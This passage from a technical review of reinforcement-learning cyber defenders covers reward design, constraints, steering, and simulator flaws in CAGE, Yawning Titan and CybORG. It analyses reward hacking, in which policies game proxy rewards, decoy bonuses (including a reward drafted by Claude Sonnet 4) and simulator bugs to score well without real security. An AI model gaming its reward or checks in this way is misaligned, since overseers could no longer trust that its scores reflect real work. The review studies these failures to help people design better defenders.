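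The ground-truth score can't settle this because it also assigns relative values to hosts, counting an office computer and the operational server equally. This is a good reason to report several measurements. Hicks and colleagues also recommend recording which hosts the attacker reaches and where the defender acts.

The standard policies mostly used Restore on enterprise hosts, as the arithmetic predicts, and changing the reward moved the rebuilding to user machines. This is good evidence that the reward as a whole shaped the behaviour. It doesn't show that the policies exploited the penalty for Restore in particular, because the sparse reward changed everything else as well. A more precise test would raise only the penalty for user machines and train again with several seeds.

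The standard policies also scored badly on the reward they were trained to maximise. They averaged −0.99 per step, or −99 per episode, and about 86 of those points correspond to their Restores. The retrained Cardiff defender lost only 16 points per episode against the same attacker under the same penalties. It had a better decoy design and three times as many training episodes. Reward hacking requires a high reward, so the constant rebuilding in MiniCAGE looks more like incomplete learning. The study compares rewards fairly under default PPO settings, but it can't show how sparse rewards would compare with the standard one in a well-tuned defender.

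### Why starting in the goal state helps

A sparse reward is usually hard to learn from because an untrained policy may never reach the state that earns it. This is less of a problem in network defence, where an episode can begin in that state, with a clean network. In the Yawning Titan task, the attacker does nothing in 10% of steps, so even a random policy receives the sparse positive reward on the first step of at least 10% of episodes. Because the defender starts at the goal, it only has to learn which actions keep the network clean or restore it.

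The sparse negative reward has the reverse problem. A policy penalised only for losing the whole network gets no signal even when the attacker holds 49 of 50 nodes, and the penalty becomes rarer as the policy improves. In MiniCAGE, policies trained with this type of reward had the most disruptions of the operational server, although this was the only event the reward penalised.

Bates and colleagues tested whether the sparse reward did better than the dense one because it was positive. They changed the sparse reward from 1 or 0 to 0 or −1, and replaced the dense penalties with 1 point for each clean node. In a 10-node network, the sparse version still did well and the dense version still did badly, so the sign was not the main cause of the difference.

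The scale of the reward is harder to rule out. In a 50-node network, the critic may have to predict losses in the thousands under the dense reward, but returns of at most 100 under the sparse positive reward. Large critic errors produce large gradients. In the PPO code used here, the policy and critic share one limit on gradient length, so a large critic gradient also shrinks the policy's update. For this reason, performance initially changed a great deal when Bates and colleagues added constants to the sparse reward. Most of the differences disappeared after they gave the policy and critic separate limits and tuned some settings.

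The same changes also fixed the weak point of the 2025 study, where ordinary PPO with the sparse positive reward had averaged 3.91 compromised nodes in the 10-node network without decoys and with the defender first. Modified PPO averaged 0.90, the best possible, in all 25 runs. The published tests of modified PPO cover only the sparse positive reward and its shifted versions. Training modified PPO on the dense rewards, with the penalty divided by the number of nodes, would show how much of their disadvantage comes from scale. The sparse positive reward also beat the dense ones with DQN, which suggests that PPO's gradient limit isn't the whole explanation.

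The advantage of a clean start may not carry over to real networks, because an intruder may already be present when the defender is switched on, and nobody can be sure that every machine is clean. Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards where the agent can feasibly reach the goal, and suggest starting with small networks where it can't.

### Bonuses that don't change the goal

Designers often add bonuses to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how good it is, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

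$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the defender does, so if the final potential is zero, the bonuses shift every policy's expected return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. By the same theorem, any other bonus that depends on the states and action will change the best policy in at least some tasks.

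Take a network that is either clean or infected. The defender loses 1 point for each step that ends infected, and it can keep the network clean with a decoy. A designer who wants to encourage quick recovery adds 3 points for every clean-up. The alternative is a potential of 3 for the clean state and 0 for the infected one. With γ at 0.99, two steps that start and finish clean are worth:

| What the defender does | Original reward | With 3 points per clean-up | With the potential |
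|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the network clean | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Lets the intruder in, then cleans up | −1 | 1.97 | −1.06 |

With the simple bonus, the agent can gain reward by repeatedly letting the intruder in and cleaning up. With potential-based shaping, it loses 3 points for an infection and regains 2.97 for the clean-up, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle. Preventing an infection and cleaning one up both receive total shaping of −0.06, so prevention still scores 1 point higher.

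In cyber gyms with a fixed episode length, the final potential should be set to zero. Otherwise, if the potential stays at 3 in the last step of a 100-step episode, finishing clean earns about 1.1 extra points, which could justify a pointless final rebuild.

Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a suitable potential can exist when the defender can't observe the full state. The cancellation doesn't depend on what the defender observes, so in a simulator the trainer could calculate the potential from the true state. It is still difficult to choose a potential that speeds up learning.

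### Rewards designed by a language model

Language models can also design rewards. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (November 2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the network simulator Cyberwheel and an expert's reward table, and asked it to make the defender more "proactive". They then used PPO to train defenders on the resulting rewards in a 15-host network. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

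| Reward table | Placing a decoy | Each later step for that decoy | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| First proactive version | +20 | +2 | −5 |
| Second proactive version | −5 | −0.5 | −5 |

In the first proactive version, a decoy placed at the start of a 100-step episode earns more than 200 points even if the attacker never interacts with it. The standard attacker's most damaging action deducts 50 points from the defender's reward. A policy can therefore earn a high reward by placing decoys, whether or not they delay the attack.

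Mukherjee and colleagues measured success separately, by the number of steps before the attacker first did damage. The figures below are the delays that the defenders exceeded in 95% of 50 test episodes:

| Attacker's reward table | Expert | First proactive version | Second proactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 steps | 11 steps | 11 steps |
| Stealthy | 13 steps | 13 steps | 18 steps |
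| Aggressive | 10 steps | 12 steps | 15 steps |

Against the standard attacker, the first proactive defender placed far more decoys than the expert's defender but delayed the attacker for less time, which is consistent with exploiting the decoy bonus. The second version, which penalises decoys, delayed the attacker for longer in two of the three conditions. But it also changed other terms of the reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

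The differences between the attackers are also less meaningful than their names suggest. The attacker followed the same script in all three conditions, and only the points for its actions changed. Each delay depends on the two or three earliest attacks among 50 episodes, so a difference of a few steps could easily be chance. The result is best read as a warning about requesting a "proactive" defender, because the word describes how a defender behaves, and the first reward function gave points for that behaviour instead of for a safer network.

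### Faulty rewards without proof of exploitation

Other published defenders had rewards with clear flaws, but the evidence that a policy exploited them is weaker. Yawning Titan's example reward, as Bates and colleagues summarise it, gives 0.5 points for doing nothing and deducts 1 point for restoring a node. It penalises compromised nodes only when they make up more than 30% of the network. In a 10-node network where the attacker holds three nodes and goes no further, a defender could earn 50 points in 100 steps by doing nothing. The full reward has other terms that might offset this. Bates and colleagues simplified the reward for their own tests and did not train a policy on the full version, so their work does not show that a policy exploited the flaw.

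*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes a defender whose reward is the negative of the attacker's last reward. If the attacker is weak and makes no progress, the defender gets close to the best possible score without doing anything. The paper acknowledges this problem. It matters most when both sides learn together, because the attacker starts untrained and the defender may be rewarded early on for doing nothing. The flaw alone doesn't show that the defender learned to do nothing, but a test against a stronger attacker would reveal whether it had.

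*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* reports that in CAGE 4, the partly adapted TERLA team, which had the extra rewards but no separate method for choosing targets, reduced losses by only 5% compared with a team that does nothing. The complete design with a single shared policy reduced them by 69%. The paper suggests that the extra rewards probably neglected some of the challenge's objectives, especially users' access to services. The partly adapted team's frequent restoring and blocking would fit this explanation, but its poor choice of targets could also account for the result, so the result isn't evidence that the team exploited the extra rewards.

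## Limiting a policy with constraints and outside rules

With a single reward, the designer has to decide in advance how many points a lost hour of service is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps security and disruption apart. The reward measures security, a second signal called the cost measures disruption, and the designer sets a limit on the cost. The training problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

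where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the limit, such as 50 uses of Restore.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

PPO has no way to handle a limit directly. The usual solution, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training:

$$L(\pi, \beta) = J_r(\pi) - \beta\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right), \quad \beta \ge 0$$

The multiplier β is the number of reward points subtracted for each unit of cost. Papers usually write it as λ, but it is unrelated to the GAE factor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

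PPO itself changes very little. A second critic predicts future costs, which gives every recorded step a cost advantage as well as a reward advantage. The clipped objective then uses a combination of the two, and the program updates β after each batch:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^r_t - \beta \hat{A}^c_t, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \beta + \eta_\beta(\hat{J}_c - d)\right)$$

Here Ĵ_c is the batch's average cost per episode and η_β is a step size. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, applies this to CAGE 4 with a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 50 Restores per episode. Suppose β starts at 0.2, and take a recorded Restore with a reward advantage of 0.45 and a cost advantage of 1, meaning that it led to one more Restore than the cost critic expected:

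| Batch | Average Restores | Update | New β | Combined advantage of the Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.2 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Limit broken | 80 | 0.2 + 0.01 × (80 − 50) | 0.5 | 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 |
| Limit met | 40 | 0.5 + 0.01 × (40 − 50) | 0.4 | 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05 |

After the first batch, PPO makes this Restore less likely, even though it improved security. After the second, the penalty has fallen enough that PPO makes it more likely again.

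A fixed penalty, such as the 1 point that CAGE 2 deducts for each Restore, is equivalent to fixing β in advance. The designer controls the size of the penalty but not how many Restores the policy uses. If the attacker becomes more aggressive during training, each Restore prevents more damage, so the policy will use Restore more often under the same penalty. With a learned multiplier, the penalty rises until the average number of Restores returns to the limit. However, β has no effect after training, and a trained policy can exceed the limit against an attacker that was not in its training.

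Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared the two approaches on eight simulated robot tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten seeds each. PPO stayed within the limit in 50% of the 24 settings when the cost was simply subtracted from the reward, and in 96% with a learned multiplier. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) also reports more violations with small fixed penalties than with learned ones.

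Policies trained with the learned multiplier were also very cautious in the robot tests, and earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two settings. Some of that caution may come from PPO's hyperparameters, since lowering the clip limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward on one task from at most 34 to about 81.

The multiplier can also make training oscillate. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that the update adds up past violations. After several batches over the limit, β stays high for a while even when the cost has dropped, so the policy becomes too cautious. β then falls too far and the cost climbs again. They added one term for the current violation and another for its trend, which damped the oscillations in their tests. In the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, this version stayed within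 the limit in 79% of settings, fewer than the plain multiplier.

### A Restore budget in CAGE 4

Silva trained PPO teams for 200 episodes with each of three seeds. Each episode had budgets of 50 Restores, 20 firewall changes and 10 Restores without visible evidence of an intruder. A hard rule blocked any action whose budget had run out.

| Defender | Average return | Average Restores | Episodes with more than 50 |
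|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| PPO team without limits | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| PPO team with limits | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| PPO team with limits and further safety features | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The limits cut Restores by 96%, but the limited team scored worse than a defender that does nothing, which also never breaks a limit. Silva argues that the lost reward is acceptable because nobody could deploy a policy that breaks its budget in every episode. That is a fair objection to the team without limits, but it doesn't make the limited team useful.

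Training for more than 200 episodes might have helped, since the retrained KEEP policies learned from about 50 times as many. H-MARL Expert uses about 37 Restores per episode without an explicit budget, so a good defender can meet this limit on average. It is also unclear how much the multiplier contributed, because the hard rule could start blocking unjustified Restores after the tenth, long before the total reached 50, and Silva did not test the multiplier without the hard rule.

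A designer can misspecify a constraint's cost function, just as they can misspecify a reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that constraints merely shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. Silva's budget for unjustified Restores, for example, counts a Restore as unjustified only if the agent's observation shows no malicious activity on any host. With one alert anywhere in its zone, an agent could restore clean machines without using up this budget, so it could gain by leaving that alert in place. None of the results indicate that a policy learned to do this.

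A limit on the average also permits rare but very bad episodes. A defender that causes 40 minutes of downtime in 99 episodes and 1,000 minutes in the hundredth averages 49.6 minutes, which is within a limit of 50. The last team in the table also had an acceptable average, but it broke the limit in about one episode in seven. Even the hard rule could not completely prevent breaches, because five agents act at once and all of them can use Restore when only one use is left.

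That team's training was meant to emphasise the worst episodes, but the published formula subtracts a tenth of the reward advantage in the worst episode of each batch of eight, which gives that episode less weight.

### Checking each action with a logic solver

A limit on an average cannot forbid a particular action, so some designs check actions one at a time. Action masking does this before the policy chooses. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an early alternative that checks the action afterwards. It uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. PPO proposes an action, and the solver looks for a way to carry it out within the rules. If there is none, the agent does not act, and PPO receives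 a penalty, updates the policy and proposes another action in the same time step.

The tests used simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, modelled on systems such as a smart grid. Detectors give each device a risk score, but there is too little energy to run them all. The agent adjusts how many detectors are on and how high a score must be before it rebuilds a device. Before each action, the solver checks the expected energy use and whether every device keeps a minimum number of detectors. After the action, a second check covers the energy actually used and the losses from rebuilding clean devices. Breaking either limit brings a penalty.

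The attacker, which won if it compromised half the devices, succeeded in well under 1% of tests. Checking actions in advance raised the average reward by 17% to 70%, depending on the attacker and the network. This is good evidence that the check helped the agent learn, but weaker evidence that it kept the agent within its limits, because the results do not include a count of violations.

Dutta and colleagues describe the method as guaranteeing that the agent satisfies all requirements, but only the first check can prevent a violation, and it depends on a forecast of energy use. The second detects a violation after it has happened. A formal rule, like a cost, also covers only what the person writing it thought to include.

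### Steering a policy after training

An organisation's priorities can change during an attack, when there is no time to retrain. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, leave the trained PPO network untouched and change only the probabilities it produces:

$$\pi(a_t | o_t) = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\pi_{\text{PPO}}(a_t | o_t) + \alpha_t\,\pi_{\text{steer}}(a_t | o_t)$$

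The steering policy π_steer needs no reinforcement learning. It scores every action by how much that action would protect one chosen attribute, which can be confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) or availability (keeping services running). It then gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability.

The tests use a modified CAGE 2 network with three additional servers. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three. The ordinary reward does not include these servers, so it does not train the PPO defender to protect them. In the adaptive version, α is 1 whenever the observation shows harm to a relevant server and 0 otherwise, so control switches completely between the two policies.

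The table gives results against an attacker that targets the three servers. Resilience loss combines the harm to all three attributes, with a weight of 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 for each of the others. Episodes are longer on the larger network, so rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Defender | Reward, 16 hosts | Resilience loss, 16 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts | Resilience loss, 61 hosts |
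|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| PPO, unchanged | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive, confidentiality | −970 | 0.28 | −4,332 | 0.32 |
| Adaptive, integrity | −903 | 0.54 | −4,500 | 0.62 |
| Adaptive, availability | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 | 0.08 |
| PPO retrained with an availability bonus | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,938 | 0.61 |

On the small network, steering towards confidentiality halves the resilience loss and lowers the reward by about 380 points. Steering towards integrity seems to achieve little, partly because the measure gives most of its weight to confidentiality. With 16 hosts, retraining with a bonus works better than steering towards availability. With 61 hosts, retraining fails because the bonus no longer leads the policy to protect the servers, but steering still works because it requires no retraining.

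Steering a defender towards availability can greatly lower its reward. On 61 hosts, the steered defender scored far below one that only monitors. Restore penalties can explain at most 500 points of that gap, since an episode has 500 steps and the defender loses at most one point per step for rebuilding. The rest must come from damage elsewhere in the network. By contrast, when the attacker ignored the three servers on the small network, the adaptive defender's reward was almost the same as that of unchanged PPO.

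The switching rule also reacts late because it responds to harm rather than to early signs of an attack, and the defender detects that harm one step after it occurs. An intruder who understood the rule might keep attacking one of the servers to hold the defender there while moving towards the operational server. Mujtaba and colleagues did not test such an attacker, but they suggest a rule that responds to earlier warnings.

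### Staying close to a trusted policy

Costs, rules and steering all require somebody to identify the harm in advance. Regularisation towards a trusted policy instead penalises a new policy for behaving very differently from one people already accept. PPO's clipping doesn't do this, because small changes over many rounds can still take the policy far from where it started.

Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, which is used in training, from the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the situations and actions that occur under the trusted policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

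In one example, a program controls a few cars in heavy traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as the cars behave like human drivers. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between average speed and short journeys no longer holds.

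They proved how much a policy can gain before the proxy becomes unreliable:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each ΔJ is how much the new policy improves on the trusted one in discounted average reward per step, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. The χ² divergence measures how much more often the new policy does things that the trusted policy rarely does. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has improved by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has improved by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the bound is −0.375, so the policy may be hacking the reward.

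The divergence covers both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes in them, which together are called its occupancy measure. Comparing actions alone can miss large differences between policies. If a defender lowers its chance of rebuilding an infected server from 10% to 5% per step, its choices at each step look similar, but the average intrusion lasts 20 steps instead of 10.

To apply the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the trusted policy's. The program deducts points for behaviour that looks unfamiliar, and PPO trains on the adjusted reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using χ² for both penalties:

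| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
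| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent to actions | Not tested |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five tasks. With the same proxy and an occupancy penalty, there was no hacking in the four tasks where that penalty differs from the action penalty, and the policy improved on the trusted policy each time. Since only the penalty changed, this is strong evidence that it prevented the hacking. It is less certain that gains of this size would carry over, because the table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy cannot measure.

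None of the tasks involved network defence, where a handwritten defender could serve as the trusted policy. Results would then depend heavily on how good that defender was. In the pandemic task, the penalised policy was only slightly better than the trusted one and far worse than a policy trained on the true reward. The guarantee also applies only if the new policy never takes an action that the trusted policy would never take in the same situation. If the handwritten defender never placed decoys, a policy that used them well would fall outside the guarantee, and a strong penalty would discourage it from using them.

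## How policies exploit flaws in the simulator

Constraints, action checks and trusted policies all depend on the simulator being accurate. A Restore budget counts simulated rebuilds, and a cost critic predicts simulated downtime. If an action works in the simulator but would fail on a real network, these safeguards do not detect the problem.

### How an error becomes a habit

The return a policy earns in the simulator is the return it would earn on the real network plus an error:

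$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

PPO increases a policy's simulated reward, because it has no other reward to learn from. A simulator error that is the same for every policy does not change their ranking, but an error that depends on what the policy does can. Suppose one defender would score −20 on the real network and −19 in the simulator, while another would score −35 and −15. Training favours the second, although it performs much worse on the real network.

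A bug in CAGE 2 shows how this could happen. Emerson and colleagues found that the simulator identifies the decoy for vsftpd, a file-transfer server, as the decoy for Apache, a web server. Each decoy in CAGE 2 catches particular attacks. The Apache decoy catches an attack on web servers, and the vsftpd decoy should catch an attack on file transfer. Suppose that, because of the mix-up, choosing vsftpd on an enterprise server sets up a working web decoy:

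1. An untrained policy chooses this action about once in 145 decisions. When it does, the intruder's web attack hits the decoy and fails, and the server stays clean for several steps.
2. The critic had expected a loss of 1 point for each of those steps. The missing losses give the decoy action a positive advantage.
3. PPO makes the action more likely. If every round contains an example and raises the probability by the usual limit of 20%, the action goes from 0.7% to 50% in about 24 rounds. That is some 49,000 environment steps, or 2% of a run of 2.5 million.
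4. The trained defender now answers web attacks with file-transfer decoys. On a real server, such a decoy would do nothing to stop a web attack.

The policy receives only an action number and the rewards that follow, so it would have no way to detect during training that the label is wrong. This sequence is hypothetical, because Emerson and colleagues documented the mislabelled decoy but not a policy that had learned from it.

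### The bugs in CAGE 2

*CybORG++* and its repository notes describe five other bugs in the simulator's actions, rewards and observations. The right-hand column gives habits that PPO could plausibly learn from each one:

| Bug | Habit it could teach |
|---|---|
| The decoy for Femitter, another file-transfer server, cannot be removed from a host | Placing the decoy once and relying on it for the rest of the episode |
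| Some exploits fail on hosts where they should work | Leaving those hosts undefended |
| Only certain types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a lost host | Rebuilding only after the exploits that trigger it |
| The defender's observation misses far more exploits on certain hosts | Treating those hosts as clean, or rebuilding them without waiting for an alert |
| Remove always reports success, even when it has failed | Moving on when the host still needs a Restore |

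CAGE 2's attacker chooses among the exploits available on a host by a fixed order of priority, and a decoy adds another option to the list. A defender might therefore also take advantage of the unreliable penalty by using decoys to steer the attacker towards exploits that don't trigger it. This would reduce the defender's recorded losses without keeping the intruder out.

Foley and colleagues gave their CAGE 2 defender a bit of memory to record whether its last action had worked. If that bit came from the simulator's success report, it was wrong after every failed Remove. It evidently helped anyway, perhaps because it was accurate for other actions.

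Remove also fails if the intruder broke in through a service running under the root or SYSTEM account. Emerson and colleagues consider this a possible feature, and it is fairly realistic, since such a service would give the intruder full control at once. In the notes' list of services, the operational server, the three ordinary operational hosts and one enterprise server run only SSH, a remote login service, under the root account. If an intruder breaks into any of these five machines through SSH, the defender has to use Restore.

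For most of these bugs, only the flaw is documented. Emerson and colleagues did not measure how the bugs affected defenders' strategies, and their notes explain the simulator's behaviour but do not examine any trained policy.

The evidence that defenders exploited a bug is somewhat stronger for the Femitter decoy. Kiely and colleagues found that the top-ranked CAGE 2 defender and another hierarchical entry concentrated on this decoy. The second-ranked defender used it heavily against B-line but spread its decoys more widely against Meander. A decoy that never goes away would encourage heavy use, so the pattern is consistent with exploiting the bug.

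The network layout could also explain the preference for Femitter decoys. Femitter is the only decoy available on two of the three enterprise servers, and B-line has to pass through one of those two to reach the operational server. A sensible defender would place Femitter decoys there even if B-line could remove them. Kiely and colleagues attribute the narrow choice of decoys to B-line repeating a fixed plan. Rerunning the same defenders with a removable Femitter decoy would help to separate the two explanations.

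Flawed models are common in the wider field too. McFadden and colleagues found modelling errors in 23 of the 66 security papers they reviewed, although they judged six of these to be minor. They warn that apparent advances in algorithms may be artefacts of simplified environments.

### Where the high scores come from

A defender can score well even when many of its actions have no effect. Claypoole and colleagues tracked how each action by two defenders submitted to CAGE 2 changed the state of the network. Certain important actions had no effect between 40% and 99% of the time, yet the defenders usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps of an exploit.

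Wasted actions barely affect the score because Restore is the only action CAGE 2 penalises. A decoy that cannot run on its host, or a Remove with nothing to remove, uses up a step but loses no points. The reward therefore does little to steer PPO away from these actions, and an agent can score well with only a small number of effective ones.

Decoys probably account for much of that effect, since they blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. If every attempt had the same 94% chance of failing, an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average for one success, a large part of a 100-step episode. If decoys blocked only half of all attempts, it would need two on average. A defender's score may therefore depend heavily on how strong the programmers made the decoys. The evidence is consistent with policies relying on unrealistically good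 decoys, but testing this directly would require running the same policies again with weaker decoys.

CAGE 2's rules for simultaneous actions may also favour some defender actions over others. According to the notes by Emerson and colleagues, an exploit takes precedence over a decoy or a Restore in the same step. An escalation to root takes precedence over Remove, but Restore takes precedence over an escalation. If an attacker exploits a server and escalates in the next step, the defender sees the alert just before the escalation, so Remove is always too late and Restore always succeeds. On a real network, the outcome would depend on which action finished first, and a rebuild is usually slow. CAGE 4 reflects this by having actions that take multiple steps. The flaw in CAGE 2 is documented, but no experiment has isolated its effect on a trained policy.

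When the turn order changed in Yawning Titan, PPO learned to place decoys instead of rebuilding nodes. This is the clearest evidence that simulator rules shape what PPO learns. Turn order is a design choice and not a bug, but real attackers and defenders don't take turns. Hicks and colleagues recommend avoiding turns where possible and otherwise testing how sensitive the trained policy is to their order.

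### Alerts no real sensor could supply

Hicks and colleagues use the term "magic" observations for information that comes straight from the simulator's records and no monitoring tool could reliably produce, such as a list of compromised hosts. Observations can also contain too little information, since a few bits per host may give the defender less than a human analyst would have.

CAGE 2 gives the defender some implausibly reliable information, though not a full list of compromised hosts. The Analyse action always reveals whether an intruder has exploited a host. Most exploits have a 95% chance of raising an alert, but guessing SSH passwords always raises one. This is the only way to break into the operational server, the most valuable machine in the network, so every break-in there raises an alert.

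A policy could learn to depend on this alarm by letting intruders get close and stopping them at the last moment. The policies that Bates and colleagues trained on the standard reward in MiniCAGE behaved this way, which is consistent with dependence on a perfect alarm if MiniCAGE has the same detection rule. There were roughly eight break-ins per episode on the operational server. If the alarm had missed 5% of them, the defender would have been unaware of about 0.4 per episode, and each missed break-in could have led to a 10-point penalty. Rerunning the saved policies with a lower detection rate would test whether they depend on the alarm being perfect.

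In one experiment, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, used PPO to train two defenders on alerts of different quality. The simulator turned each attack step directly into an observation. One defender received exact alerts, while the other received alerts with false-alarm and miss rates of 1% each for every type of attack step.

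They then tested both on a cyber range, a network of 37 virtual machines, where the alerts came from rules applied to system logs. The rate of false alarms there was 1.7% per attack step when the network had no simulated users and 3.3% when it did. The defenders could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network, and both actions had a cost for lost availability. The table gives average costs against an attacker that took the fastest route to its target, so lower numbers are better:

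| Defender | Decisions to wait, all tests | Total cost without users | Total cost with users | Cost of the defender's own actions, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact alerts | 85% | 6,307 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Trained on noisy alerts | 94% | 3,214 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| Does nothing | 100% | 2,904 | 2,883 | 0 |

The defender trained on exact alerts intervened more than twice as often as the one trained on imperfect alerts, and caused most of the damage itself. In its simulator, an alert always meant an attack, so reacting to every alert was a good strategy. Training on imperfect alerts more than halved the total cost when users were present.

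This is good evidence that training with perfect alerts can create a harmful habit, because the defender's behaviour changed when the experiment changed the alerts. The evidence would be stronger with several training seeds, since Nyberg and colleagues compared only one policy of each kind. Training with noisy alerts didn't completely solve the problem. Both defenders did worse against this attacker than one that does nothing, partly because the scenario heavily penalises lost availability.

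### Predictable attackers, missing users and artificial endings

The scripted attackers in CAGE 2 follow fixed patterns that a policy can memorise. B-line always moves from user machines 1 and 2 to one enterprise server and from machines 3 and 4 to another. It then attacks the third enterprise server and finally the operational server. It never touches the three ordinary operational hosts, so a defender trained only against B-line has no reason to protect them. Meander also follows a strict order of preference and takes its targets in the order they became available, so an early scan can reveal which machine it will exploit next.

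The policies chose different decoys against B-line and Meander, which is consistent with their learning each attacker's habits. This alone doesn't establish a harmful dependence, because a good defender should adapt to its attacker. Cardiff's defender did depend on such habits, as shown when it mistook a slowed-down Meander for B-line, but that dependence came from a handwritten rule, not from PPO.

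Without simulated users, the defender's job is easier because there are no false alarms from ordinary activity and no one's work to disrupt. Bates and colleagues describe a CAGE episode in their 2023 experiments as a contest between two actors, the attacker and the defender. Almost every CAGE 2 entry scored a perfect zero against the inactive attacker Sleep, and Kiely and colleagues concluded that the defenders could recognise the absence of a threat. Recognising this is much easier when ordinary activity doesn't set off alerts.

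Simulated users can also undo a defender's work. In an early version of the tests by Nyberg and colleagues, users could switch on machines, and they kept restarting the ones the defender had shut down. The researchers eventually disabled this behaviour but noted that real users with poor security training might do the same.

Fixed episode lengths are another simplification, since a real network doesn't reset after 100 steps and an intruder may wait for months before acting. Hicks and colleagues warn that a fixed horizon prevents the agent from learning about anything beyond it and biases the agent towards short-term gains. Nyberg and colleagues trained on episodes of 120 to 300 steps, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on a particular ending. The flaw is documented in CAGE 2, but the published action counts don't show that any defender learned to exploit it by neglecting intrusions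 near the end of an episode.

### A policy that failed outside its simulator

The closest documented case of a policy exploiting a simulator flaw involves an attacker. In *CybORG*, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) trained agents to break into a Windows machine on a very small simulated network. The agents used a DQN with a memory of earlier observations. Training ended once an agent could gain full control within ten steps, and every training run succeeded.

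The researchers then ran 21 of these agents ten times each on an emulated network, using virtual machines and a standard hacking tool. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 attempts, or 66%, but almost half of them succeeded every time and four never did. If every attempt had the same 66% chance of success, an agent would fail all ten about once in 50,000 cases. Bad luck therefore can't explain the four complete failures, which must be due to what those agents had learned.

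Standen and colleagues examined one failure in more detail, in which the agent had not used the action that routes an attack around the network's firewall. They thought its policy had probably overfitted to an artefact that appeared in the simulator's observations but not in the emulator's.

This is stronger evidence than suspicious behaviour alone, because the policy failed when it moved to a system without the artefact. But many other things changed at the same time, and the paper doesn't report repairing the simulator and retraining the policy. The evidence is also about a DQN attacker, so it doesn't show that a PPO defender would fail in the same way.

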